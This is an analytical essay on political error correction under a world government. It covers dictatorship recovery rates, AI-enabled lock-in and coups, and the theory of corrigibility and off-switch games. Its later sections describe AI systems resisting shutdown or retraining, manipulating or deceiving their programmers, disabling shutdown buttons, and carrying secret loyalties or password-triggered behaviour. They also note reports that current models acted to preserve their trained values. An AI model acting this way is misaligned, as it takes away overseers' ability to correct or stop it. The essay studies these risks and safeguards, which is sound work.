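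Foreign countries have also helped remove rulers by taking them in. Ferdinand Marcos left the Philippines for Hawaii in 1986 on American aircraft, instead of fighting the crowds in Manila. Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities became much less likely to go into exile after 1998, when Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet was arrested in London and exile stopped looking safe. A world dictator would have no foreign country to flee to, so he would have more reason to fight to the end. A constitution could let an independent region shelter a ruler who resigned, but that would mean letting some terrible crimes go unpunished, and the ruler would have to believe that the region would still protect him after he lost power.

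### Failure and recovery

Somin assumes a 1 percent risk of dictatorship each year, which compounds to 63 percent over a century. He leaves out the possibility that people get their democracy back.

Let a be the yearly chance that democracy fails and b the yearly chance that it returns. In the long run, failures and returns must balance. If D is the share of time under dictatorship, then a(1 − D) = bD, which gives

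D = a / (a + b)

The table uses Somin's 1 percent for a. Like his figure, the values for b are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of return (b) | Average length of a dictatorship | Chance of living under one in year 100 | Long-run share of time under one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3% | 333 years | 56% | 77% |
| 0 | forever | 63% | 100% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of a to b. Making dictatorships ten times harder to escape therefore does as much harm as making them start ten times as often. A designer who works only on preventing a takeover neglects the equally important task of making a dictatorship easier to end.

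Daron Acemoglu and colleagues counted 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals in separate countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries spent roughly as many years under democracy as under dictatorship, so each year a democracy had about a 2 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship had between a 3 and 4 percent chance of becoming a democracy. At those rates, a country would spend a little over a third of its time under dictatorship.

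When a dictatorship falls, another dictatorship often replaces it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, collected data on 280 autocratic regimes and report that about half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another. If a world dictatorship had a 6 percent chance of collapsing each year, the annual chance of a return to democracy (b) might therefore be only 3 percent.

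Nobody knows how much b, the rate at which dictatorships become democracies, depends on foreigners. If half of the 122 transitions would have failed without foreign help or example, the long-run share under dictatorship would rise from 37 to 54 percent. But foreign powers have also destroyed democracies, as the United States did in Guatemala in 1954, so a, the rate at which democracies become dictatorships, might be lower in a world state. Somin argues that it could be higher, because most people alive today have never lived in a stable democracy or have done so only briefly. He thinks the world's average political development is closer to that of Germany in 1933 than to that of modern Western Europe.

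Constant rates also leave out the worst case, a dictatorship that never ends. Suppose a is 1 percent and b is 3 percent, but one dictatorship in ten makes itself permanent. The order would recover from most of its dictatorships and might look resilient for centuries, but on average it would fall into a permanent one after about 1,300 years.

### Term limits, divided forces and courts

**Term limits** set a date by which a ruler must leave, so people can agree that he has broken the rule even if they disagree about whether he governs badly. When term limits have failed, it has mostly been through legal changes. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 by 2,958 votes to two. Bolivia's voters refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court ruled the next year that the limit violated his human rights. Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's limit in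 2008 by becoming prime minister under an ally, then returned as president.

Mila Versteeg and colleagues reported in 2020 that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their terms since 2000 had tried to stay on. Many failed, usually because of broad political resistance. Courts seldom stopped them. Nigeria's Senate, for example, refused Olusegun Obasanjo a third term in 2006.

**Divided command of force** keeps any one person from controlling every armed unit. In Sudan, it helped remove a ruler but later led to civil war. Omar al-Bashir built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019, after months of protests, the army and the militia both turned on him. They overthrew a civilian-led government together in 2021, then went to war with each other in 2023. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes. Several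 million of them have fled abroad, which would be impossible under a world government.

Erica De Bruin's research on coups shows a similar trade-off. Rival forces make a coup less likely to succeed, but creating a new force can provoke the army into attempting a coup. Most rulers also keep all the forces under their own control. A designer would want the forces to answer to different elected bodies, with a clear rule about which force may act when those bodies disagree.

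**Independent courts** can declare that a ruler has broken the law, but they rely on others to appoint their judges and carry out their orders. On its first day in May 2021, El Salvador's newly elected legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements soon allowed President Nayib Bukele to run for a second consecutive term, which earlier rulings had forbidden. He won easily in 2024, and in 2025 his party abolished presidential term limits. Most voters supported him throughout, and their support helped his party overcome these safeguards.

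El Salvador lost its term limit because its constitutional court had already lost its independence, and a designer should expect safeguards to fail together in this way. If each of three safeguards independently fails against one attempt in five, all three will fail less than 1 percent of the time. If one party appoints the judges, commands the troops and can amend the constitution, all three may fail together in close to one attempt in five. Giving these powers to bodies that different people elect at different times would keep a party from gaining all of them by winning a single election.

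South Korea removed a president without bloodshed and with little involvement from foreign governments. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed them while 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. The vote to end martial law was possible partly because many soldiers hesitated to use force, a check that would disappear if a ruler could replace soldiers with obedient machines.

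## Keeping AI from making a regime permanent

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. If machines did that work, a ruler could choose machines that always followed orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such machines could let an institution pursue almost any fixed goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

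They call a feature of society locked in once most of the uncertainty about its long-run future is gone. They note that this covers both a regime that preserves its founder's hasty opinions and a society that has thought hard, stays open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. The difference matters to a designer because only the open society could still correct itself.

### Four things that have changed states

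Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence. They list four things that have caused states to end or change in the past, and explain how each might stop doing so.

| Source of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
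| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology and ways of living | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could adopt or ban any invention |
| Rebellion | An army deserts its ruler | AI soldiers stay loyal and outnumber any rebels |

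The case that ageing limits a dictator's rule is weaker than it looks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. But those dictators also had rivals, and their guards could betray them, so ageing would matter more for a ruler who faced neither threat.

New technology can change a society's values by favouring groups that already hold different ones. Farming, for example, brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this happens only when the groups start out fairly equal. A coalition that already dominated the world could have its AI workers use the new technology before anyone else gained much from it.

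The institution could keep its goals fixed by storing them in AI minds. Officials could start up an original copy of an AI judge and ask what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can do with the writers of the Bible. They could also regularly reset AI workers to a tested state and have other systems supervise them between resets.

The institution could even assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight leading AI chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 each decade. After two tenfold falls, the cost would be about 7 percent of the world's 2022 output.

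Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It would have little need to censor ideas, because people's opinions couldn't threaten it. Its subjects might therefore notice its mistakes and argue freely for something better, but have no way to bring it about.

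### What the argument assumes

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- AGI exists and can do every job the institution needs.
- The institution can give AI systems the goals it intends. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.
- Those goals stay fixed, or other systems catch and reverse any change.
- The institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time.
- It tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible.
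- No alien civilisation or cosmic catastrophe interferes.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that such an institution could preserve information and defend its dominance, and less sure that it could keep AI goals fixed. They are most confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, because it could survive that long while stopping all progress. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if aliens don't interfere. They don't claim that anyone will want to build one.

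### Two meanings of error correction

Error correction in computing restores a stored message to its original form. A method that does this extremely well can prevent the correction of political errors, because the original may itself be wrong and need changing.

Suppose three AI judges each store a world constitution's rule on who may vote. The entry has two possible values, "landowners only" and "everyone", and the founders chose "landowners only". Each year, a random fault has probability p of switching the entry in any one copy. At the end of the year the judges compare copies, and technicians change any copy that disagrees with the majority. Faults can change the rule only if they hit at least two copies in the same year, which has probability

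3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 percent, this comes to about 0.03 percent. Over a century, a single copy would have a 63 percent chance of at least one fault, while the three-copy rule would have about a 3 percent chance of changing.

Suppose a judge switches its entry because of a good argument that everyone should vote. The other two entries still read "landowners only", so the technicians switch it back. Comparing the copies shows which one differs, but not whether it is broken or right. If each judge independently has a 10 percent chance per year of being persuaded, and the technicians undo every minority view, the same formula gives the chance of reform.

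| Copies | Yearly chance that faults change the rule | Yearly chance that the argument changes it | Average wait for reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 36 years |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million | 0.09% | about 1,100 years |

This exaggerates the delay if a good argument persuades most of the judges at once. But Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution afraid of change could design simple AI systems to recognise such an argument and keep it away from the judges. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy, and so preserve even values that would prove incoherent if anyone examined them.

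They acknowledge that these methods block changes most people would welcome as well as changes nobody wants. They suggest the methods would be better used to protect an institution against every source of change except a few it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. If the stored rule is "hold free elections and obey the result", restoring the original rule helps people keep correcting everything else. It would also preserve any mistake the founders made about who counts as a voter, unless the rule let voters change that too.

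### Facial recognition and unrest in China

No government has anything like an AGI workforce, but China's police have used simpler AI against unrest for years. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested how well it worked. The study matched news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

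When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Fast-growing places might have both more protests and more money for police, so the economists repeated the estimate using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This raised the estimated effect to about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

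Simply comparing places with more and less AI wouldn't show whether it reduced unrest, because agencies bought it where they expected trouble. The researchers instead looked at how prefectures reacted to weather that tends to bring on unrest. This weather had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

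Police agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their jobs were skilled desk jobs. The contracts also helped the companies that supplied the AI. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, including programs for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

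Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end before the recent advances in AI. Still, their result weakens the case for relying on protest to correct a government. Some researchers think that news of local unrest helps Beijing monitor its local officials, so a government that prevents protests may also lose a source of information.

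### How a few people could seize power

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), human security forces limit what a government can do to its people in two ways. They might overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it harms them or the communities they come from too badly. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both limits, and a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on officials.

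Suppose a president needs at least 60 of 100 army units to obey an illegal order, and each unit has an even chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the president succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If all of them run the same AI system, which also has an even chance of obeying, the president succeeds half the time. Real soldiers watch what other units do, so their decisions aren't independent either, but their decisions are less alike than those of copies of one program.

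AI could also reduce the number of people who have to know about a coup. If a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving it away, it stays secret about 8 percent of the time. With three people, it stays secret about 86 percent of the time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical plot of this size inside an AI company, where an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new system that nobody outside the company can use. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gather power for themselves.

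In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discusses three routes to a coup. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have a secret loyalty built into them, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable ones. The episode gives a chance of about 10 percent for an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, which is a judgement because there are no past cases to count.

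Rapid technological change would make such attempts harder to stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. A parliament with four-year terms would then face about forty years' worth of new technology between elections. Learning by trial and error would be too slow for some decisions.

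These routes are dangerous in any political order, but more so under a singleton. If plotters seize one state among many, people elsewhere still have their own governments, armies and AI systems, whereas plotters who seized a world government would control all of these.

### Whether anyone could become dominant

Goldstein and Salib reply that the lock-in argument leaves out the most important question, which is how an institution would gain uncontested dominance over the whole world. No institution in history has had it. They treat this as a question about institutions rather than technology. Elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from gaining that kind of control, and they see no obvious path from AGI to dominance if AGI arrives in liberal democracies.

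Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the great powers might agree to create such an institution, perhaps by building AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people with different values would accept a permanent settlement. People can already use contracts, laws and elections to make commitments of different lengths and strengths.

Goldstein and Salib's reply is a strong argument against the idea that AGI leads naturally to lock-in. It is much less useful to the designer of a singleton, because a singleton can by definition prevent threats to its supremacy. Creating one makes true the assumption that Goldstein and Salib find hardest to believe. Their reply still supports dividing power inside the singleton, so that no office is as dominant as the whole system.

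In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak part of his own case that this century could be the most important ever. Advanced technology could remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as sources of change, but he thinks competition between societies is the source most likely to survive. Even that competition could end if one power gained a huge technological lead, or if the great powers agreed to divide up space and leave one another alone, and a singleton would end it from the start.

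Karnofsky also notes that a society that resists lock-in has to keep resisting it, while one that wants lock-in may need only a few years to make it last indefinitely. A political order meant to last for thousands of years therefore can't rely on most of its leaders being well-meaning.

### Who owns the machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits may have less reason to listen to its people, because it doesn't need their work. Goldstein and Salib answer that comparing such states to oil states is misleading. Rulers of oil states can ignore their citizens because the state owns the oil and sells it abroad. If citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on those citizens, who could shut down production or refuse to pay taxes.

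They recognise that their answer depends on who owns the machines. They distinguish a world in which a government owns one dominant AGI from worlds with many owners. A world government that owned its own AI factories would resemble the oil state, except that it wouldn't need foreign customers. Private ownership might not be enough by itself, because if machine police obeyed the government, it could seize the factories of owners who went on strike.

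### Whether AI systems would stay loyal

Goldstein and Salib also question the assumption that AI agents would be loyal. The agents might have goals that conflict with those of the leaders they serve, much as human supporters do. For example, if the agents were poor, they might demand a share of the wealth.

Finnveden and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AGI's goals could change. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so learning new facts can change what someone wants. If AGI works the same way, copying its data correctly won't keep its goals fixed. The meaning of a goal could also shift as the system's understanding of the world changes. Their solution is to have freshly started or less experienced copies check the others. Among military threats to the institution, they are least sure about hacking, since a single attack might do worldwide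 damage if power were concentrated enough.

AI systems that disobey a dictator might well bring down the regime, but that would not amount to correction. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to control AGI, the world will probably be ruled by misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those people intended. People would then have lost all power to decide.

### Possible safeguards

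Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, even from a president or the head of the company that made them. This would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse. But rulers have often escaped term limits by changing the law, and a system that refused only unlawful orders would have obeyed them. Developers might help prevent this by naming specific acts that AI systems must never assist, such as arresting members of parliament to prevent a vote.

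Even if AI systems were trained to refuse to help make a regime permanent, someone could retrain them to comply. If nobody could retrain them, they would preserve their designers' mistakes. A constitution could instead require several separately elected bodies to approve any change to the systems and the government to publish it before it took effect.

Day-to-day control could follow the same principle, with the army, police and courts using AI systems from different developers and no person able to command all of them. This would make it harder to corrupt every system at once, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving many parties access to the most advanced AI, and spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. A world government could spread them across self-governing regions.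 Wider access to advanced AI also gives more people the means to build dangerous weapons, so a designer might share control of the systems without letting everyone use every capability.

Independent inspectors could check AI systems for secret loyalties before a government used them. The tools that would help a dictator check that AI workers were loyal would also help a parliament check that they weren't loyal to a dictator. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that testing might miss an AI that behaves badly only when it meets a particular input, such as a password, that it can easily recognise but that is practically impossible for testers to produce. They suggest examining the system's internal workings and supervising it whenever something unprecedented appears, but it is uncertain how well people will be able to understand those workings.

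The simplest safeguard is to keep enough people in the forces that can arrest or kill. A state whose enemies have faster robot armies may think it too dangerous to rely on soldiers who hesitate. A world government would have no such enemies, so it could accept slower forces, and its constitution could require human crews and commanders. To save money, a later government might try to abolish this requirement, but the crews and commanders would still have the weapons when it tried.

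## Whether a superintelligent singleton could revise its own values

Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be a superintelligent machine that governs by itself. Such a machine might not need human crews, who can refuse orders. It would probably be very good at correcting ordinary mistakes. If a farming policy failed, it would notice sooner than any ministry and think of more alternatives. A mistake in its values would be harder to correct, because the machine would use those same values to judge whether anything had gone wrong.

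### Why an agent protects its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions. A utility function scores each possible outcome, and the system chooses the action with the highest expected score. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, that would be one of the worst changes possible by its present goals, because the agent would spend its future destroying what it now values.

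In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He calls this tendency goal-content integrity. The agent will still change its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. A machine whose final goal was to prevent famine might switch from wheat to rice, but it would have no reason to give up that goal.

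A superintelligence might keep a bad goal even though it would, by definition, outperform people in nearly every field, perhaps including ethics. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could therefore understand every moral argument against its goal and still have no motive to give it up. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan very well without being able to grasp them.

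The thesis concerns what is possible and does not show that bad goals are likely. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions that seriously pursued philosophy might end up behaving in similar ways, whatever values they started with. In that case, a singleton with bad values could reason its way out of them, but only if those values let it take philosophy seriously.

The argument for goal-content integrity also assumes that the machine has definite goals to protect. Omohundro thinks competition pushes agents towards them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and rivals can profit from such inconsistencies. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it doesn't expect to meet anyone trying to exploit it. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could keep vague or conflicting goals,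 which might make it easier for it to change its mind. But Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite itself to look for every possible weakness, including ones that nobody is exploiting.

### When an agent would change its goals

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- **Signalling to others.** If others can inspect its goals, it might make keeping promises a final goal so that they will trust it.
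- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** It might have the final goal of becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- **Storage costs.** It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of space and will probably never matter.

Most of these exceptions would apply less to a singleton than to an agent among equals. It wouldn't need anyone's trust, and it would control the world's computers, so storing its goals would take a trivial share of its resources. It would adjust its goals to suit people only if its present goals already gave weight to their wishes.

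Signalling could still give the machine a reason to change its final goal before it became supreme. If several great powers could block its rise, and they insisted that it first adopt the final goal of obeying amendments passed by a world assembly, it might agree in order to gain power. If its goal had really changed, the machine would protect the amendment rule for as long as it lasted, because of goal-content integrity. The great powers would have to verify the change before giving up their ability to stop the machine, and nobody yet knows how to verify such a change reliably.

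A designer could also use the exception for preferences about one's own goals. Bostrom compares it to deciding to have a child. People who don't much like children when they decide may still expect to come to love their child for its own sake. A machine could similarly have the final goal of coming to value whatever people would endorse after careful thought. It might then change many of its values while keeping that goal.

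### Learning what a fixed goal requires

Suppose the founders build a machine whose final goal is to make people's lives go well. It is considering two theories of what this means. According to theory A, lives go well when they are long and comfortable. According to theory B, they go well when people run their own lives.

The machine can act on A at once, which scores 100 if A is right and 10 if B is right. Or it can first find out which theory is right. It then scores 100 if A is right and 90 if B is right, less 5 for the cost of the inquiry. If p is its confidence in A, the expected scores are:

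Acting at once: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

Inquiring first: 95p + 85(1 − p) = 85 + 10p

| Confidence in A | Act at once | Inquire first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 90 |
| 93.75% | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 99% | 99.1 | 94.9 |

Inquiry lowers the score by 5 points either way and adds 80 if B is right, so the machine should inquire when the chance of B is above 5 in 80, which means its confidence in A is below 93.75 percent. If inquiry lowered the score by only 1 point, that threshold would rise to 98.75 percent, and if it lowered the score by nothing, the machine would never lose by inquiring. Delay should harm a singleton less than a machine with competitors, since no one can overtake it while it thinks.

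The calculation is reliable only if the machine's confidence matches the evidence. If it is 99 percent sure of A when the evidence justifies only 50 percent, it will act at once. It will calculate an expected score of 99.1, but machines in its position will average 55, when they would have averaged 90 by inquiring.

If the founders instead make theory A itself the final goal, the machine scores 100 by its own standard when it makes lives long and comfortable, whichever theory is right. Inquiry would lower its score by 5 points and give it no information it could use. It would refuse to switch to B even if it were certain that the founders had meant B. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that such a machine would have a reason to deceive its programmers, since they might change its goal if they discovered the mistake.

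The first machine might abandon A for B and appear to have changed its values completely, but it would only have learned what its original goal required. It can correct anything that is a mistake by the standard of its final goal. If the founders defined "people" to exclude some beings whose lives matter, no amount of research into how people's lives go well would lead it to include them.

### Giving the machine a procedure

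Founders who don't trust their own values could give the machine a procedure for finding better ones. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

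Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes strongly coincided. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent, so the process would not be a simple majority vote.

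The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, particularly when the wishes came from imagined people very unlike us. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but probably not filling everyone's life with them. The machine would leave options open where the future depended on choices humanity had not yet made. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way.

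Yudkowsky's procedure could protect a world order from its founders' moral mistakes. Founders in 1750 might have written slavery into a list of permanent values. But a machine following the procedure might have worked out that slaveholders would have rejected slavery if they had known more and been more like the people they wished to be.

The procedure could also rewrite or replace itself, but the existing version would have to approve the new one. If the existing version gave too little weight to some people's wishes, it might choose a successor with the same fault. It could correct this fault only if the people it did count would want the others to count as well.

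A more practical problem is that nobody could check the results. If people hated what the machine did, it might have misjudged their wishes, or they might have approved if they had known more. The machine could answer every complaint by claiming that they would have approved. Yudkowsky recognises this danger in human politics, and would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks different precautions apply to machines. But people living under a machine singleton would be even less able to test such a claim, because they couldn't inspect its calculations or compare its rule with another government's.

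### A machine that accepts correction

Another approach is to build a machine that lets people correct it even if its values are wrong. Soares and colleagues call such a machine corrigible. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and any new systems it builds must also be corrigible. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

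Penalties for bad behaviour are unlikely to make a superintelligent machine accept correction. If the programmers penalised "deception", the machine would still have a reason to influence them, and it could search for ways to do so that fell outside their definition of deception. Making the machine uncertain about its goal may not be enough either. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers assume they can complain if it does something alarming. The machine might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

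"Corrigibility" looked for a utility function that would make a machine respond properly to a shutdown button, and found that the reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose the machine expects to score 100 if it keeps running, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its programmers will press the button. It could manipulate them to lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but doing either would reduce its score by 2 if it kept running.

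| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage them from pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.0 | **93.2** | 54.8 |
| 100 | **100.0** | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| 150 | 120.0 | 103.2 | **144.8** |

The highest score in each row is in bold. The machine talks its programmers out of pressing the button if the reward is low, and provokes them into pressing it if the reward is high, perhaps by doing something frightening. It lets them decide for themselves only when the reward is close to what it would have scored anyway, which is between 94 and 100.4 with these numbers.

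But a machine that scores the same whether or not people press its shutdown button gains nothing by keeping the button working. If it could gain one point by using the button's parts for something else, it would do so, and nobody could then shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) describes a case of this kind. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal yet met all their conditions, even for this simplified problem.

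Nayebi (2026) still uses these conditions, and presents corrigibility as a more neutral aim than specifying all human values. That makes it attractive for a world order, because founders from different religions might never agree on what the machine should value but might agree that people should be able to change its values later.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a machine a positive reason to accept correction. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan without asking, propose the plan and let the person decide, or switch itself off.

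Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 70 percent chance of helping the person by 10 points and a 30 percent chance of harming her by 20. Acting without asking is worth 1 point on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the person knows what is good for her, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so asking is worth 7 points on average. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision gives it information about whether the plan is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm her.

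Real people make mistakes, but with these numbers the robot should still ask unless the person chooses wrongly more than 46 percent of the time. If it is instead 99 percent sure that the plan is good, it should ask only if she is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might consider every human government similarly incompetent, and it might be right about that for most practical decisions.

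Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the machine learns a person's preferences from her choices. They find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. A machine that had studied people for centuries might have little uncertainty left. The original game also assumes that the person can judge the plan as well as the machine can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine with private information may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. People under a superintelligent singleton would know far less than the singleton about almost everything it proposed.

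Carey's objection concerns a machine that is certain but wrong, since one that was certain and right would hardly need an off switch. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a gamble worth either 2 points or −50, depending on what a person wants. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong, which makes the machine believe the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it believes the gamble is better than the safe action either way. It ignores an order to shut down because nothing it could learn from the order would change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the gamble loses 50 points, which is enough to make the average result negative whatever orders the person gives.

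If the programmers design the machine to obey the shutdown order regardless of its calculations, the average rises to 0.9 points. The losses return if the machine finds a way to bypass the button.

A mistaken prior (the probabilities a machine starts with) can cause the same problem. If the founders give some moral view a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because the machine updates by multiplying and zero times anything is zero. Founders who were sure that computer programs could never suffer might build a machine that could never revise that assumption.

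A trial period would not reliably catch such faults. Carey discusses a test in which the machine at first follows a person's choices and gains independence only if it predicts them accurately. Suppose it treats a good action and a similar bad one as the same. It will predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action every time. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that people can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible, but he doesn't provide one.

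### What developers ask of current models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when Claude's other ethical judgements favour doing so. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid retraining or shutdown. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, also rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in their own right.

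Anthropic's approach differs from the off-switch game in that Anthropic wants Claude to support oversight even if Claude isn't persuaded by the argument for it. If training worked as intended, this would partly answer Carey, because a model that was wrongly certain of its own judgement would still accept correction. But a constitution only describes what a company hopes to achieve, and researchers have reported that in tests some models acted to preserve the values their training had given them.

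These results are evidence that goal-content integrity applies beyond imaginary utility maximisers, since nobody gave the models an explicit utility function. They are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a model's values can vary with the wording of a request, and models are trained on many stories about AI systems that resist their makers. A more capable machine might protect its goals more consistently, or it might better understand why its makers wanted to be able to change them. Good behaviour in today's models is also limited evidence, because they haven't had a singleton's opportunities. Their developers can retrain them, and customers can switch to a competitor's model.

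### Who may correct the machine

Corrigibility doesn't settle whose corrections the machine should accept. Soares and colleagues write about "programmers", which makes sense for a research project, but in a singleton those programmers would have power over everyone. A machine that accepted any change they made would obey a dictator who took over their offices, just as it had obeyed a parliament.

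Anthropic's constitution offers a partial answer. If someone steals the model, or the company's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but still not resist retraining or shutdown. A usurper would then be unable to use the machine until he had retrained it. A machine that resisted him would be a stronger safeguard, but only if it could be trusted to recognise a usurper, and a machine with bad values might mistake any reformer for one.

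If an elected assembly could always shut the machine down or change its goals, the assembly, rather than the machine, would be the highest authority. It would then need the same safeguards as any other world government, including a way to remove its leaders.

The assembly would also have to be able to survive without the machine. If the machine ran the world's farms, power stations and hospitals, switching it off might kill millions of people, so nobody would dare. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining a safe shutdown is itself difficult. To keep the off switch usable, a world order would need stores of food, people who knew how to run essential services, and perhaps an older and simpler system ready to take over.

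The people deciding whether to correct the machine would also depend on what it had told them. Even if it never lied, it might have run their schools and chosen their news for a century, which would make it partly responsible for their satisfaction with its values. The assembly would need advisers and records that the machine did not control.

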